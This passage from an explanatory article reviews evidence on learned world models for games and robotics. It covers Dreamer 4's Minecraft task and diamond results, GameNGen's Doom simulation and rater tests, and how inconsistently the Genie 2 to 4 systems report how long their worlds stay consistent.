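A person who plays inside a model tests it in a way that recordings can't, because the player chooses actions that nobody in the data may have taken in that situation. Hafner and colleagues chose 16 Minecraft tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, and had a human player attempt each one inside several models, starting from a single picture:

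| Model | Context, in seconds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, small | 1.6 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, large | 1.6 | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 | 14 of 16 |

The large Oasis model could place torches and open a door, but after the player placed a few blocks, it added large structures that nobody had built. These probably looked like plausible Minecraft, since people who place blocks are often building something, but they broke the rule that a block appears only where a player puts it.

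A gap of nine tasks is too large to be luck, but Dreamer 4's developers also picked the tasks and ran the test. A larger, independent set of tasks would better test how general the advantage is. Even in Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

The other test was whether an agent could learn something useful inside the model. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent learned only from the recordings and never practised in the real game. Hafner and colleagues then tested each policy in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes:

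| Policy | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from the Gemma 3 vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning inside the model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds from recordings alone. It found them in seven of 1,000 games (0.7%), compared with none before it practised inside the model. If practice had made no difference, all seven successes would fall on the same side, before or after practice, only about once in 64 times. The iron pickaxe is stronger evidence that practice helped, because a rise from 169 successful games to 290 can't be luck in the test games. However, these figures average over games, not training runs, so they don't show how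 much the results would vary if the agent were trained again.

The table also shows how much each of the two uses of a world model helped. Training the policy on the model's features raised success with the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, and practising inside the model added another 12 percentage points. In the 2018 racing game, an M with random weights worked as well as a trained one, but here learning to predict apparently gave the policy much better features. Part of that gain may come from extra data, since the world model was trained on all the recordings and the policy trained from scratch used only the relevant part.

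Hafner and colleagues divided the problem into tasks with their own rewards, and during the real games a fixed list of 25 instructions led the agent from mining logs to mining diamonds. The model therefore never had to simulate 20 minutes at once. The result supports learning in rollouts that start from recorded situations and end in a value estimate, but it isn't evidence that the model stays accurate for 24,000 steps. Hafner and colleagues also don't report how often the policy succeeded inside the model, so nobody can compare that with its success in the game, a comparison that was revealing in the 2018 Doom experiment.

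M needed an action for every frame, but most video on the internet comes without actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model recovered 85% of the accuracy gained from actions by one measure of picture similarity and all of it by another. It also responded fairly well to actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in videos without actions, recovering 76% and 80% by the same two measures.

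### Doom again, six years later

GameNGen can be compared with the 2018 model because both simulate Doom, though different parts of it. M generated one room with monsters along the far wall. GameNGen generates whole levels, with doors, weapons, and counters for health and ammunition, at 20 frames per second. It represents each frame with 5,120 numbers, while the 2018 model used 64. It learned from 70 million frames recorded while an agent learned to play, compared with about 2 million frames in the 10,000 random games used in 2018.

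Valevski and colleagues showed ten people short clips of the simulation next to clips of the real game. The raters picked out the real one 58% of the time for clips of 1.6 seconds and 60% for clips of 3.2 seconds, where guessing would give 50%. In a further test, with clips taken after someone had played in the simulation for 5 to 10 minutes, the raters did no better than guessing.

The pictures therefore don't get worse over several minutes. But each clip in the second test lasted only three seconds, and the raters watched without playing, so they could not have noticed if a door that was open a minute earlier was now closed. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulator's weaknesses, could often tell the real game from the simulation after a few seconds of play.

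GameNGen's context covers only 64 frames, slightly more than three seconds. Much of the game's state persists for longer because it is visible on the screen. The counters show how much ammunition is left, and the view shows where the player is. The screen doesn't show whether the monsters in the last room are dead, and the model can only partly infer this from the counters.

Giving the model more than four past frames hardly improved its predictions. The signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted pictures rose from 20.9 to 22.3 decibels when the context grew from one frame to four, but by only another 0.1 when it grew to 64. This test may understate the value of memory, because it measures the accuracy of the next frame, for which old frames rarely matter. Valevski and colleagues suspect that a model would need a different architecture or training method to make good use of a longer history.

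Some of the model's predictions reverse cause and effect. If a player keeps shooting at nothing, a normal-looking enemy may appear, because the agent in the recordings usually shot when enemies were present. A policy trained inside this model could create enemies by shooting, just as moving in a certain way could extinguish fireballs in M. Recordings of a skilled player always contain such correlations between the player's actions and what is already there.

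Random play has fewer of these correlations, but it doesn't reach as much of the game. Valevski and colleagues compared a model trained on recordings of the agent with one trained on recordings of random actions. After three seconds of generated play, the two models scored similarly in areas near the starting point (20.9 and 20.2 decibels). Farther away, the model trained on the agent's play produced much better pictures (20.2 and 16.5), and in the most distant areas both models did badly. This supports Ha and Schmidhuber's view that random play was enough for them only because their tasks were simple.

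GameNGen far surpasses the 2018 model in appearance and scope, but there is weaker evidence that it learned the game's rules. The 2018 controller that learned inside M also survived in the real game, which was possible only if M roughly reproduced the relevant rules. Valevski and colleagues built their simulator for people to play and judged it by the images it produced.

### Worlds generated from a description

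Dreamer 4 and GameNGen each simulate one game. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new environment that a user can move through from a text description or an image. Genie 2 could in theory run for up to 60 seconds, but according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, it often began to produce errors much earlier.

Genie 3, the successor to Genie 2, runs at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that its environments remain largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. In their example, trees beside a building stay the same when they leave the view and return. The researchers also placed a separately trained agent in generated worlds and gave it goals to reach, but they published no success rates.

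Genie 4 appeared in October 2026 and adds sound and more realistic movement. As in Genie 3, users can change a world while it runs, for example by asking for new weather. Paying subscribers got access on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction, but Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Gangwar describes this as twice as long as in Genie 3, although Genie 3's makers had claimed several minutes.

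These figures may describe different things, such as the length of a session and the time before errors become obvious. Without a stated method, they can't show whether Genie 4 drifts more or less than Genie 3. Zidan and colleagues' survey lists fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems, and the durations reported for these systems are a good example:

| System | Reported duration | How measured | By whom |
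|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | Pictures still convincing after 5–10 minutes; 3-second context | Raters compared 3-second clips | Its developers, Valevski and colleagues |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6-second context; 20-second test videos | FVD on 0.8-second pieces; 16 tasks for a human player | Its developers, Hafner and colleagues |
| Genie 2 | Up to 60 seconds, often less | No method given | Reported by Engadget |
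| Genie 3 | Several minutes; visual memory of up to a minute | No method given | Its developers, Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 4 | About one minute, or up to two | No method given | Its developer, Google DeepMind, and Gangwar |

Duration alone is a poor measure of progress, because a full game inside the recurrent network M already lasted 2,100 steps, or about a minute, in 2018.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects in Genie 4 can shift over time, especially in long sessions, after several complex changes, or as the user moves around. The published demonstrations are shortened recordings. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that viewers noticed a castle tower change from square to round within about ten seconds and a motorcyclist gain a helmet. These observations show that such errors occur, but not how often.

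Each of those frames could look real. A round tower is as plausible as a square one, so a measure of realism would miss the change, and only a test that returns to the same place would catch it. Popular AI suggests putting an object behind a wall, walking away, and checking on return whether it is still there, over many runs. Realism is also weak evidence about physics, since a watermelon that bursts convincingly in one clip doesn't show that a heavier one would fall with more force.

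Robots need this kind of accuracy more than people playing a game do, because a policy that relies on a wrong rule can fail on a real machine. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 180 hours of robot-arm recordings, and people could then steer the imagined arm to lift objects or flip a bowl. Google DeepMind shows Genie 4 generating a robot that follows a plan written by its language model Gemini. Neither demonstration includes success rates. The Hamiltonian version of Nvidia's Cosmos model was tested on simulated robot tasks, but the measured gains were small.

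### Tracing a failure to its cause

Dreamer 4 differs from Oasis in its training loss, tokenizer and context length, among other things, so the score of 14 tasks against 5 shows which model is better for these tasks but not why. The step-by-step comparison of designs isolates individual changes, but it measured FVD, not the number of tasks a player could complete. A change that makes pictures sharper might not help the model follow the rules of block placement.

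Genie 4 is even harder to interpret because it works with a Gemini model. According to Gangwar, the Gemini model breaks a complex request into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps when the user intervenes. If a long sequence of events unfolds correctly, the cause may be the predictor or Gemini's corrections. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose without an explicit 3D model of the scene, but that description doesn't explain what produces it.

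Knowing a model's design helps narrow down the cause of an error. A player in Dreamer 4 might look at a wall, turn away, and find a different wall on turning back. If 15 seconds have passed, the frames that showed the wall have left the context, so the model may have lost the information. If only five seconds have passed, those frames are still available, which points to drift or a failure to use the context. Users of Genie 4 can run the same experiment, but they don't know how much of the past the model receives, so they can't tell lost information from drift.
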